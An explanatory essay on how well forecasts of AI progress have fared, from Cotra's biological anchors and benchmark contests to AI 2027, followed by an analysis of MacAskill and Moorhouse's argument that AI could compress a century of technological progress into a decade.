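### Why did Cotra's forecast move?

In a 2020 report on "biological anchors", Ajeya Cotra forecast when transformative AI would arrive. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she describes this as AI that would make the economy grow about ten times as fast. She made several guesses about the computation needed to train such a system, most of them based on biology. One started from the human brain, and another from all the animal brains in the history of evolution. She took a weighted average of these guesses and calculated when developers could afford that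 much computation. The median date was around 2050.

Cotra assumed exponential growth, but at too low a rate. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander compares her report's assumptions with later estimates by Epoch AI. Cotra expected effective computing power, which counts better algorithms as well as more and cheaper chips, to grow 3.6-fold a year, while Epoch's estimate is 10.7-fold. A trillion-fold increase takes about 22 years at Cotra's rate and 12 at Epoch's.

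Cotra was close on spending and on the price of chips. Most of the gap came from algorithms, which became about 200 percent more efficient each year instead of the 30 percent she had assumed. Her main source was a paper on image recognition, in which the computation needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68 percent a year. She lowered that figure because researchers can improve faster on a narrow, well-defined test than on something as broad as transformative AI. Later research suggested raising it instead, since image recognition at that level had become an easy task and algorithms were improving faster on hard ones.

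Cotra had already moved her forecast earlier in 2022, mostly for other reasons. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), her probability of transformative AI by 2036 rose from 15 to 35 percent, and her median moved to about 2040. The most important reason was that she now thought AI would only need to automate most AI research, because the resulting systems could then automate the rest of science. She also found that she had put the computation a dollar could buy in 2020 almost ten times too low. At 3.6-fold growth a year, correcting that mistake moves the forecast less than two years earlier.

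*Contra Alexander's half-defence of bio anchors* disputes that one bad number was to blame. Averaging several estimates helps only if each is roughly sound, and the evolution anchor consisted mostly of computation by nematode worms, which tells us little about how hard it is to build AI. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, so keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the date. This defends the result better than the method, because the extremes might not have cancelled.

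Transformative AI does not exist yet, so Cotra's forecast of the 2050s has not been proved wrong. Both writers treat it as a failure because they are comparing it with the dates other forecasters favour today. Later data do contradict her growth rate for algorithms, but a date calculated from the corrected rate is still a forecast.

### Tests that AI passed early

Forecasts of test scores are easier to check. In mid-2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They expected 12.7 percent by mid-2022. The actual score was 50.3 percent, which they had not expected until 2025. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), forecasters were too low again in Steinhardt's next contest, and AI experts underestimated progress even more. Researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in mid-2022 thought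 it would be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, but ChatGPT came out that November and could write one.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a larger contest in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on the subjects and others were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities the participants gave to outcomes that later occurred. MMLU tests knowledge of many academic subjects, and QuALITY tests understanding of long texts.

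| What happened | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

An event with a probability of 20 percent should happen one time in five, so no single row proves a mistake. But if the experts' probabilities had been right and the four questions independent, the chance of all four results occurring together would have been only about 1 in 500. That figure overstates the evidence against the forecasts because the questions were not independent, since one unexpectedly good model can do well on several tests. Still, both groups were surprised in the same direction on all four questions.

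The institute now also surveys the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a standing group of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and others. In late 2025, the panel's median forecast for the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, was 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent on a set of problems from the third quarter of 2025.

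A reader pointed out that this apparent five years of progress in a few weeks came from a set of only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while four earlier models had solved one each. A model with a true success rate of 14 percent would solve five or more about one time in 20. Luck is therefore an unlikely explanation, but it becomes more likely when many models take the test and only the best result counts.

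In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80 percent success rate. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey began, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that METR published a result of 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed.

### Forecasts that were too fast

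In April 2019 Elon Musk said he was very confident that Tesla would have self-driving taxis the following year. Tesla started a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car to supervise. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless service to the public in 2020, but only in part of the Phoenix area.

Forecasters have overestimated test scores too. *2025 in AI predictions* records a public forecast that by the end of 2025 a model would score 75 percent on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. The best score was 37.2 percent.

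*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, is the most detailed forecast that has so far proved too fast. In it, AI takes over programming, then AI research, and reaches superintelligence during 2027. Its authors thought somewhat slower progress was more likely. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project estimated that progress in 2025 ran at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. It later put the figure at about 75 percent.

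The individual measures behind the overall figure varied widely. The best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test with real software problems, was 74.5 percent in mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85. OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, at about 20 billion dollars instead of 18 billion, but its valuation reached 500 billion dollars about four months later than predicted. METR's 80 percent time horizon grew at 66 percent of the pace on the authors' published graph, but that graph contained an error. The horizon grew at 104 percent of the pace in a central forecast from the underlying model.

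The authors also graded their own predictions and had to choose how to combine the results. They averaged over categories such as revenue and computing power. When they weighted all 15 predictions equally, the median pace was 84 percent, but almost half of those predictions were about computing power.

The gap may have widened in 2026, at least for time horizons. At the scenario's speed, the 80 percent horizon would reach about three working weeks by the end of the year. To get there from the three hours that METR measured in May, it would have to double more than five times in less than eight months. Revenue again did better against the forecast than valuation. *AI 2027* forecast that the leading company would have annualised revenue of 55 billion dollars and a value of 2.5 trillion by 2026. In September, Axios reported from unnamed sources that OpenAI's recurring revenue was close to 70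 billion a year, and Bloomberg reported that the company was seeking funding at a valuation of about 1.4 trillion.

Forecasts of more general abilities have also moved later. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the median date for "weakly general AI" moved from 2027 to 2028 between August 2025 and July 2026, so the expected wait hardly shrank. The AI Futures Project's forecasts also got later during 2025, but the group then reported a small shift toward earlier dates in *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026).

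Anthropic has forecast powerful AI by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* puts the chance of that at about 6 percent. People who doubt a particular date can still expect fast progress. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), a researcher who had expected progress to be slower in 2026 than in 2025 came to expect it to be faster.

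### Does the error depend on the question?

In a survey around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast test scores, revenue and public opinion for the end of that year. Having one group make all these forecasts at the same time makes it easier to compare the different kinds. Most of the group had some professional or academic experience with AI, and half expected machines to outdo human workers at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results.

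| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research problems) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
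| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

On tests, these forecasters did much better than the earlier groups. They were almost exactly right twice, too low twice and too high once. The overestimate may partly reflect a flawed test. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 SWE-bench problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59 percent of them, or about one sixth of the whole benchmark, had faulty test cases that reject correct solutions.

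Forecasters underestimated revenue the most. Part of the cause was an outdated starting value, since the three companies' revenue had already reached about $6.4 billion by the end of 2024. But many forecasters also expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and it grew 4.8-fold. Tripling the correct starting value would have given only $19.2 billion.

People do not always underestimate how fast AI spreads. The same forecasters expected public concern to grow far more than it did. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard*, which grades a well-known 2024 essay on the approach of superintelligence, put AI revenue well below the roughly 100 billion dollars a year that the essay had sketched. Driverless cars can also spread more slowly than chatbots, because they have to be reliable before they can carry passengers, while a company can sell millions of subscriptions to a chatbot that makes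 mistakes.

General intelligence is the hardest case, because the date depends so much on the definition. In late 2023 AI Impacts asked 2,778 researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They gave this a 50% chance by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the previous year's survey. For full automation of every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116. The two dates are almost 70 years apart, though they should be close together because occupations are made up of tasks.

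The Forecasting Research Institute's panel used a stricter definition of AGI than many people do. The system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 percent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. If that happens, the median forecast for the date is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

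The panel itself decides whether AGI has arrived, so participants have to predict each other's opinions as well as the technology. Forecasts of a panel's future opinion are easy to misreport as forecasts about the world. Critics found this mistake in the Forecasting Research Institute's account of an earlier question, and a commenter on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* thanks it for correcting the text.

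The median also leaves out a lot of disagreement. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in the forecasts to differences between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. The great majority of the forecasts were for much slower progress than AI company leaders have warned of.

### Is exponential growth bias the cause?

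*Why The World Is Underestimating AI Progress* attributes the low forecasts to exponential growth bias, and gives the growth of solar power as another example. If experts have this bias, they should also underestimate other technologies that people expect to grow quickly, but in the 2022 contest they overestimated carbon removal. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million.

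The revenue forecasts don't fit the bias well either. Forecasters who expected revenue to double or triple every year were already thinking in multiples. They chose too small a multiple, as Cotra did for algorithms.

The panel's time horizon forecasts allow a closer test, because each group forecast both the 80 percent horizon at the end of 2026 and when it would reach eight hours. The table takes the growth each group expected between April 2026, when the horizon was 1.5 hours, and the end of the year, and continues it beyond 2026 in two ways, one with a constant doubling time and the other with a constant number of hours added per year.

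| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours with constant doubling | Eight hours on a straight line | Group's own median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2027 | 2028 | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2027 | 2029 | 2037 |

Only the superforecasters' date matches a straight line. The experts and the public gave later dates for the horizon than a straight line through their own forecasts would. Exponential growth bias alone cannot explain this. They may have expected progress to slow down or thought it might stall, which would push back the date by which success is more likely than not. Some may never have compared their two answers. These explanations are hard to separate because the institute asked for forecasts, not growth rates.

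Caution probably explains some of the low forecasts, because a forecaster who wrongly predicts something dramatic looks more foolish than one who is slightly too conservative, as many others are. Cotra admits to a related pressure to stay near her 2020 dates, since the further she moved from them, the less reasonable they would make her look. But most people around her expected AI soon and criticised her dates only for being too late, which pushed her towards earlier ones. The panel as a whole has moved slowly. On a ten-point scale of how important AI will be by 2040, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

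Vague definitions can explain why forecast dates for AGI are so far apart, but not why experts were wrong about the MATH benchmark or the Mathematical Olympiad, where the scoring was clear in advance.

People's view of the forecasting record depends on which forecasts they remember. Someone who remembers MATH and ChatGPT will think expert forecasts are always too slow, while someone who remembers Tesla's taxis will think they are always too fast. The best protection is a complete list of forecasts made in advance, such as the one kept by the annual State of AI Report. By its own grading, 33 of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025 came true, 13 came partly true and 23 failed. The Forecasting Research Institute also chose its questions before anyone knew the answers, so selective memory cannot explain the four low forecasts in its 2022 contest.

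For test scores and revenue, the most plausible explanation is therefore that forecasters expected slower growth than occurred. They might have done better by extending the current trend. Across all 38 questions that the institute has graded so far, including those on climate and weapons, individual participants did not beat a simple algorithm that extended the trend. They also did not beat one that assumed no change, partly because many of the questions concerned things that change slowly or rarely happen.

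Forecasters' short-term records also don't help us decide whose long-term forecasts to believe. In the same contest, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between how accurate people were on the graded questions and how much danger they saw from AI and other threats by 2100.

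## What would a century of change in ten years look like?

At ten times the historical pace, about eight months would have separated the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb, and the Cuban missile crisis would have followed less than two years later. MacAskill and Moorhouse use examples like these in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* to help readers imagine AI driving a century of technological progress in a decade. They expect trouble mainly because human thinking and human institutions would not speed up along with the technology.

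### The years 1925 to 2025 in one decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse list what happened between 1925 and 2025, from penicillin and jet aircraft to the internet and decolonisation, and imagine all of it happening in the decade after 1925. Each event then falls a tenth as far from the start of 1925 as it really did:

compressed date = 1925 + (real date − 1925) / 10

The US Army set up the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, in August 1942, 17.6 years after the start of 1925. With the century compressed into ten years, those 17.6 years become 1.76, so the project begins in October 1926. The United States bombed Hiroshima on 6 August 1945, 20.6 years after the start of 1925. On the compressed timeline, the bombing comes in late January 1927, between three and four months after the project begins.

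On the same scale, the Second World War lasts about seven months and the first people walk on the moon in mid-1929. The number of transistors on a computer chip grows a million-fold in four years. That takes twenty doublings, so the doubling time falls from two years to about ten weeks.

Durations shrink in the same way. Atomic Archive's *Timeline of the Cuban Missile Crisis* dates the start of the crisis to 16 October 1962, when President John F. Kennedy first convened his advisers. It ended on 28 October, when the Soviet Union agreed to withdraw its missiles from Cuba. The crisis lasted 13 days, or 312 hours, so at ten times the speed it would last about 31 hours. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's compressed version, Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer an ultimatum from the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev, and Vasili Arkhipov, a Soviet naval officer, has less than an hour to talk his submarine's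 captain out of firing a nuclear torpedo.

The 20 minutes correspond to 3 hours and 20 minutes of real time, but it is unclear which interval that was. Khrushchev's demand that the United States remove its missiles from Turkey had arrived by the time the advisers met on the morning of 27 October, and the *Telegram of President Kennedy's Reply to Chairman Khrushchev's Letter* (1962) is marked 8:05 p.m. The meeting and the telegram were about ten hours apart, or one hour when compressed. In *Thirteen Days*, the president's brother Robert Kennedy (1969) recalls that he and another adviser drafted the reply in 45 minutes, which would compress to four and a half minutes.

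### When people do not speed up

If everything became ten times faster, including clocks and thoughts, those four and a half minutes would feel like 45, the two men would write the same letter, and history would take the same course. In an interview with the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill says it is a philosophical question whether such a change would mean anything.

Speeding up technology alone has the same effect as slowing down everything else, so MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a second way to imagine the accelerated decade. In this version, technology changes as it really did between 1925 and 2025, but everyone is awake for only 1 hour and 40 minutes a day, about a tenth of the usual time. Over the century, people have only ten years' worth of waking hours in which to understand a hundred years of inventions.

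This picture is too optimistic in one respect. A country that votes every four years holds 25 elections in a century, even if its voters are sleepy, and several generations of politicians come and go. In a real decade it holds two or three, and many of the same people stay in charge throughout.

Some institutions also have fixed schedules. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the US Food and Drug Administration, which in 2020 held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID-19 vaccine almost a month after the companies announced their trial results. One possible reason is that the agency must announce such meetings at least 15 days in advance. At ten times the pace, technology would advance as much during those 15 days as it used to in five months.

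MacAskill expects science to speed up much more in mathematics and computer science than in fields that depend on slow experiments. For instance, an ideal trial of how diet early in life affects life expectancy would take about 70 years, no matter how clever its designers were.

The missile crisis fits this account less well than the other examples. Faster invention brings new weapons sooner, but it does not by itself make ships cross the Atlantic or soldiers build launch sites ten times faster. If technology alone had sped up, the crisis might have come 21 months after Hiroshima instead of 17 years, but Kennedy could still have had thirteen days to resolve it. He would have had less experience of nuclear weapons to draw on. The crisis would have shrunk to 31 hours only if the weapons and the opponent had also acted faster, which is more plausible for cyberattacks than for shipping missiles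 to an island.

### Would Kennedy have decided differently?

Robert Kennedy, the attorney general and his brother's closest adviser, wrote that if the advisers had debated the crisis in public and had to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a course "filled with far greater risks". MacAskill and Moorhouse quote this remark without the condition about publicity, so it supports their argument about speed a little less directly than it seems to.

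The main decision of the crisis took six days. According to the US State Department's *Cuban Missile Crisis*, all the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued for an air strike followed by an invasion. On 22 October the president chose a naval "quarantine" of Cuba instead. At ten times the speed, those six days become about 14 hours, less than the 24 hours Robert Kennedy had in mind.

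Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, describes the likely alternative in the Christian Science Monitor's *Fifty years after Cuban missile crisis* (2012). He reports that Robert Kennedy had no doubt his brother would have ordered an air strike and then an invasion if he had been forced to choose within the first 48 hours. The president did not know that the Soviet commander in Cuba had about 100 tactical nuclear weapons, and Allison thinks the commander would almost certainly have used them.

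This is still one participant's opinion about something that did not happen. *Robert Kennedy and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2007) traces the heroic view of Kennedy's role in the crisis to his own memoir, which also contains the remark. He took part in the deliberations, so he had reason to think they mattered.

Kennedy's account of 27 October gives some support to his view. When the president's advisers heard that a missile had brought down an American spy plane over Cuba, they agreed almost unanimously to attack early the next morning. The president asked for proof that the plane had not crashed by accident and for a review of what an attack might lead to, then decided not to attack the next day. The first reaction was the more dangerous one, as one would expect from the argument about speed, although reconsidering it took hours rather than days.

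Kennedy also wrote that time is not enough, because a president needs advisers who disagree with each other. His example is the Bay of Pigs, the failed American-backed invasion of Cuba in 1961. Officials had planned it for more than a year, and by his account almost no top government officials objected.

### From fission to a treaty

MacAskill and Moorhouse's nuclear example stops before the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. Their formula gives the following dates.

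| Event | Real date | At ten times the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of nuclear fission | December 1938 | May 1926 |
| Bombing of Hiroshima | August 1945 | January 1927 |
| China becomes the fifth country to test a bomb | October 1964 | December 1928 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty enters into force | March 1970 | July 1929 |

The treaty entered into force 31 years after the discovery of fission, which compresses to about three years if diplomats also worked ten times faster. If they instead needed as long after Hiroshima as they really did, 24.6 years, the treaty would enter into force in 1951 on the compressed timeline. If technology advanced at ten times its old pace throughout, the world would by then have seen almost 250 years' worth of new technology since the bomb, reaching the level otherwise expected around 2190.

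The result depends heavily on how long the fast pace lasts. If technology returned to its old speed in 1935, after the ten years in the original exercise, the total would be about 96 years' worth of progress instead of 250.

Governments also spent much of those 24.6 years learning how easily nuclear weapons could spread, partly from the French and Chinese tests in 1960 and 1964, rather than negotiating. With faster technology, those warnings would have come sooner, and serious negotiations might have started sooner too. Only 5.4 years passed between China's test and the treaty's entry into force. At ten times the pace, those 5.4 years would bring 54 years' worth of technological progress, still more than the world saw between the discovery of fission and the treaty.

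### Other versions of the claim

Amodei forecasts 50 to 100 years of medical progress in five to ten years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". He expects neuroscience to speed up by the same amount, and thinks this could cure most mental illness.

Amodei is open to the idea of 1,000 years of biological progress in five to ten years, but very sceptical of 100 years in one, even though 1,000 years in ten is the same average pace. The two views are consistent because he has in mind a minimum delay rather than a maximum speed. Cells and animals take time to grow, and some experiments can't begin until others have finished, so researchers could run any number of projects side by side and still have to wait for the first results.

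He estimates what a century of progress would contain mostly by extending past trends. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to about 75 in the twentieth century, so he suggests it could double again to 150. He acknowledges that the earlier gain came from preventing premature deaths, mostly of children, while the next would require slowing ageing.

Amodei's prediction for cancer goes further than the trend he cites. He notes that death rates have been falling by about 2 percent a year, and suggests that reductions of 95 percent or more are possible. At 2 percent a year, the death rate would fall by about 87 percent in a century, and a 95 percent reduction would take almost 150 years. Even in a field with a measurable trend, it is hard to say what "a century of progress" includes.

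In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil (2001) describes a speed-up that began long before AI. He claims that the rate of technological progress doubles about every decade. He expects a century of progress, at the 2001 rate, in 25 years, and about 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century.

You get both figures if you count each decade at the rate reached by its end. Ten years at twice the old rate, ten at four times and five at eight times add up to 100 years of progress. If the rate rises smoothly instead, the first century of progress takes 30 years, and the total for the twenty-first century is about 15,000 years. On the smooth curve, the first decade to contain a century of progress runs from about 2029 to 2039.

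Kurzweil also cites a Nobel laureate who had said that self-replicating machines built at the scale of molecules were a hundred years away. Kurzweil agreed that the work would take a century at the 2001 rate of progress, so by his arithmetic the machines were due around 2026. Nobody has built them, but that doesn't disprove the doubling, because the laureate may have underestimated how much work was left.

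*How Much Progress?*, a post on Princeton University's CITP technology policy blog, objects more generally that if progress doubles every ten years, there was as much of it between 1992 and 2002 as in all of human history before that. Kurzweil can partly answer this, because he believes progress used to double more slowly. But he counts the entire twentieth century as only 25 years of progress at the 2001 rate, and on the smooth curve the 1990s alone account for about seven of those years.

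Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in *The "most important century" blog post series* (Cold Takes, 2021) that AI could automate science and technology and so bring a deeply unfamiliar future much sooner than most people imagine. He does not give a fixed rate. In one of his thought experiments, people gain the ability to copy human minds, which leads to an explosion in productivity.

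Karnofsky also argues in Cold Takes that today's growth is abnormal, because the galaxy doesn't have enough atoms to sustain it for another 10,000 years. An economy that grew by 2 percent a year for that long would become about 10⁸⁶ times as large. Growth must therefore slow down, speed up further or collapse at some point, but that is no reason to expect it to speed up this century rather than slow down.

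| Version | What speeds up | By how much | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacAskill and Moorhouse | Technology, science and ideas as a whole | At least 10 times, for a decade | The average pace of the last century |
| Amodei | Biology, medicine and neuroscience | At least 10 times, for 5 to 10 years | What human scientists would achieve without AI |
| Kurzweil | All technology | Doubling every decade | The pace in 2001 |
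| Karnofsky, in Cold Takes | Science and technology | No fixed rate | Today's growth |

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that progress could speed up by much more than a factor of ten, perhaps even fitting 1,000 years of progress into a decade. He compares this to a medieval king who learns that he is descended from monkeys and, a couple of months later, has to replace his bows and arrows with atomic weapons to face a country he has never heard of. At that pace, the people in the earlier example would be awake for ten minutes a day.

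### How much does the exercise prove?

Imagining the past century's changes compressed into ten years shows what a tenfold speed-up would mean, but is not evidence that one will happen. Unlike the scenario *AI 2027*, this thought experiment makes no dated predictions that could be checked. MacAskill argues for the forecast separately, using arguments about research effort, and acknowledges that superforecasters do not share many of his views.

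The choice of events strongly affects how the accelerated decade feels. MacAskill and Moorhouse dwell on nuclear weapons, where speed looks frightening. Speed looks better in the case of penicillin, which Alexander Fleming discovered in 1928 but doctors could not give to large numbers of patients until about 1944. At ten times the pace, the wait would have been 19 months, and many people who died of infections would have lived. Most of Amodei's examples are cures, so a similar speed-up sounds like a triumph in his essay. MacAskill and Moorhouse say they are claiming only that fast progress would be harder to manage than slow progress, not that it would be worse.

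MacAskill and Moorhouse's list also mixes causes of change that would speed up with others that would not. They use "technological progress" broadly, to include intellectual advances, and they list feminism, fascism and decolonisation. These are largely changes in how people think and organise themselves, which their argument implies would lag behind technology. If only technology had sped up, the atomic bomb would have been possible by January 1927. That is six years before Hitler came to power, with no world war to build it for, and nobody can say what governments would have done with it.

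The hardest problem is that progress has no unit of measurement. MacAskill and Moorhouse average over all fields, so if mathematics, computer science, computational biology and similar fields advanced enough, they would count a decade as containing a century of progress even if medicine and particle physics made none. Suppose half of all fields advanced twenty times faster than usual and the other half did not advance at all. The average would be ten times the usual rate, but if the second half included everything that depends on laboratories and factories, the decade might produce nothing comparable to penicillin or the atomic bomb. A president might then face no more new weapons than before, even though mathematicians and programmers would struggle to keep up with their own fields.

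## Could AI make technology advance ten times faster?

A tenfold speed-up is possible if the supply of skilled thinking is the main limit on research. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is more likely than not once AI can do nearly all of that thinking. Newer data mostly support their 2025 figures. The weak point in their argument is the assumption that more thinking can largely make up for slow experiments, trials and factories. In 2026 AI began to speed up AI research noticeably, but companies outside the AI industry still report very little effect.

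### When AI matches human research effort

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* starts its argument from two growth rates. Human research effort grows by about 4 percent a year, while AI research effort, measured by the number of remote workers needed to make the same contribution, grows about 25-fold a year.

The figure of 25 comes from multiplying two trends. Running a model of a given ability becomes about ten times cheaper each year, and the computing power available for running models grows about 2.5-fold. A company that used both gains to run more copies of the same model would have 25 times as many a year later. The price of running a model fell from 20 dollars per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for GPT-3.5 in late 2022 to about 4 cents for a faster and better model by March 2025.

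As long as AI does little research, even this growth barely changes the total research effort. But once AI does 1 percent as much research as people do, it catches up in less than a year and a half. The table starts when the two are equal and counts human effort at that point as 1.

| Years after parity | Human effort | AI effort | Total | Growth of total in the past year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | |
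| 1 | 1.04 | 25 | 26 | 13-fold |
| 2 | 1.08 | 625 | 626 | 24-fold |
| 3 | 1.12 | 15,625 | 15,626 | 25-fold |

In the first year, total effort grows only 13-fold, because humans supplied half of it at the start. After that, it grows almost as fast as AI effort alone.

MacAskill and Moorhouse say that AI effort is growing at least 600 times faster than human effort, based on yearly growth of 2,400 percent for AI and 4 percent for humans. Comparing doubling times gives a ratio of roughly 80, because AI effort doubles about every two and a half months and human effort about every 18 years. The choice of measure affects their claim that research effort would still grow far more rapidly than before if AI progress slowed by a factor of 100. Dividing 2,400 percent by 100 leaves growth of 24 percent a year, which supports the claim. If the doubling time became 100 times longer instead, AI effort would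 grow by about 3 percent a year, more slowly than human effort does now.

### How much technology does the extra effort buy?

Doubling research effort does not double the pace of technology. Researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work, and discoveries get harder because people make the easy ones first. MacAskill and Moorhouse put both effects into one equation, which they adapt from economic growth theory:

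growth rate of technology = α · S^0.75 · A^(−2.4)

Here S is total research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. The exponent 0.75 means that doubling the effort speeds up progress by 68 percent. The exponent −2.4 means that each time the level of technology doubles, the same effort produces less than a fifth of the previous growth rate. This steep decline is consistent with the historical record. Between 1930 and 2020 the effective number of researchers rose about 20-fold, while the rate of technological progress stayed roughly constant.

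Making technology advance ten times faster immediately requires research effort to rise by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or 21.5. Discoveries then also get harder ten times as quickly, so effort must grow by 40 percent a year, instead of the usual 4, to keep up the pace. Over a decade, that growth multiplies effort by another 29, for a total increase of about 620-fold. If effort grows smoothly instead of jumping at the start, it has to double every year, reaching about 1,000 times its original level after ten years.

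At current rates, the total would grow almost 8,000-fold in the first three years after parity. But the argument does not depend on those rates lasting. In MacAskill and Moorhouse's conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing for lack of electricity by the time AI reaches parity. Algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year, and the computing power for running models doubles. AI research effort then grows fivefold a year, or ten-million-fold in a decade. Their equation converts this into about 300 years of progress at the old pace. Elsewhere the paper gives the low end of its range as ten-billion-fold, which is a thousand times more than its table supports, but even ten-million-fold growth is far above the required 1,000-fold.

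The equation measures technology by its effect on productivity, which grows by 1.25 percent a year at the old pace. A century of such growth multiplies productivity by about 3.5. The model therefore predicts that people could produce much more with the same labour and equipment, but it does not identify which inventions would make this possible.

### Have the 2025 figures held up?

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect more recent estimates of the same trends.

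| What grows | Yearly growth in the 2025 paper | Yearly growth in estimates collected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power in the largest training runs | 4.5-fold | 4- to 5-fold |
| Efficiency of training algorithms | 3-fold | 1.5- to 10-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 2.5-fold | 3.3-fold (all AI chips) |

If the computing power for running models grows as fast as the total stock of chips, AI research effort grows about 33-fold a year instead of 25-fold. Little data on training runs since 2024 is public, so the first row is less certain than it looks.

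The estimates for algorithms vary so widely partly because they measure different things. The lowest is for small models, whose efficiency improved 1.5-fold a year, compared with 2.5-fold for the largest models. The highest covers the whole process of making a model, including what companies do after initial training.

The gap between small and large models weakens the conservative scenario, because it suggests that some algorithmic improvements help only in larger training runs. If training runs stopped growing, efficiency might improve only 1.5-fold a year. AI research effort would then grow threefold a year, or about 59,000-fold in a decade. That is still enough for a century of progress, but it exceeds the growth needed by a factor of about 60 rather than 10,000.

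MacAskill and Moorhouse also assume that companies devote a constant share of their computing power to research. In July 2026 OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. That share can't keep growing so fast, because it can't exceed 100 percent, but the increase shows how quickly a company can redirect AI towards research once the models are good enough.

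### Work that keeps its old speed

So far we have treated research as if it were all thinking. Suppose a project takes ten years, of which researchers spend eight thinking and two waiting for experiments. If AI does the thinking ten times faster, the project takes 2.8 years, which is about 3.6 times as fast. Even if the thinking took no time, the project would still take two years, so faster thinking can make it at most five times as fast. The table shows the same calculation for other shares of time spent thinking.

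| Share of work that keeps its old speed | Rest is 10 times faster | Rest is 100 times faster | Rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 30% | 2.7 times | 3.3 times | 3.3 times |

On this view, a tenfold speed-up is out of reach if more than a tenth of the work keeps its old speed.

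MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for physical work, but in a way that sets no such ceiling. About 70 percent of spending on research and development goes on labour, so they give thinking a weight of 0.7 and physical labour and equipment a weight of 0.3:

S = C^0.7 · P^0.3

If thinking (C) increases 1,000-fold and the physical side (P) does not change, research effort rises 126-fold. In the table, a physical share of 30 percent limits the speed-up to a factor of 3.3. The results differ so much because extra thinking can replace missing laboratory work without limit in the equation but not at all in the table. MacAskill and Moorhouse rely on the equation to conclude that physical limits raise the required increase in AI effort from about 1,000-fold to 10,000-fold.

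Some replacement is clearly possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that with abundant AI labour, a laboratory could put the equivalent of millions of years of work into designing its experiments and analysing the results. AI could also reuse old data and run simulations, while people moved from desks to laboratories. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins, which would have taken millions of researcher-years with laboratory methods. But a company can't determine from a protein's structure whether a drug that acts on it is safe, so it still has to test the drug on patients.

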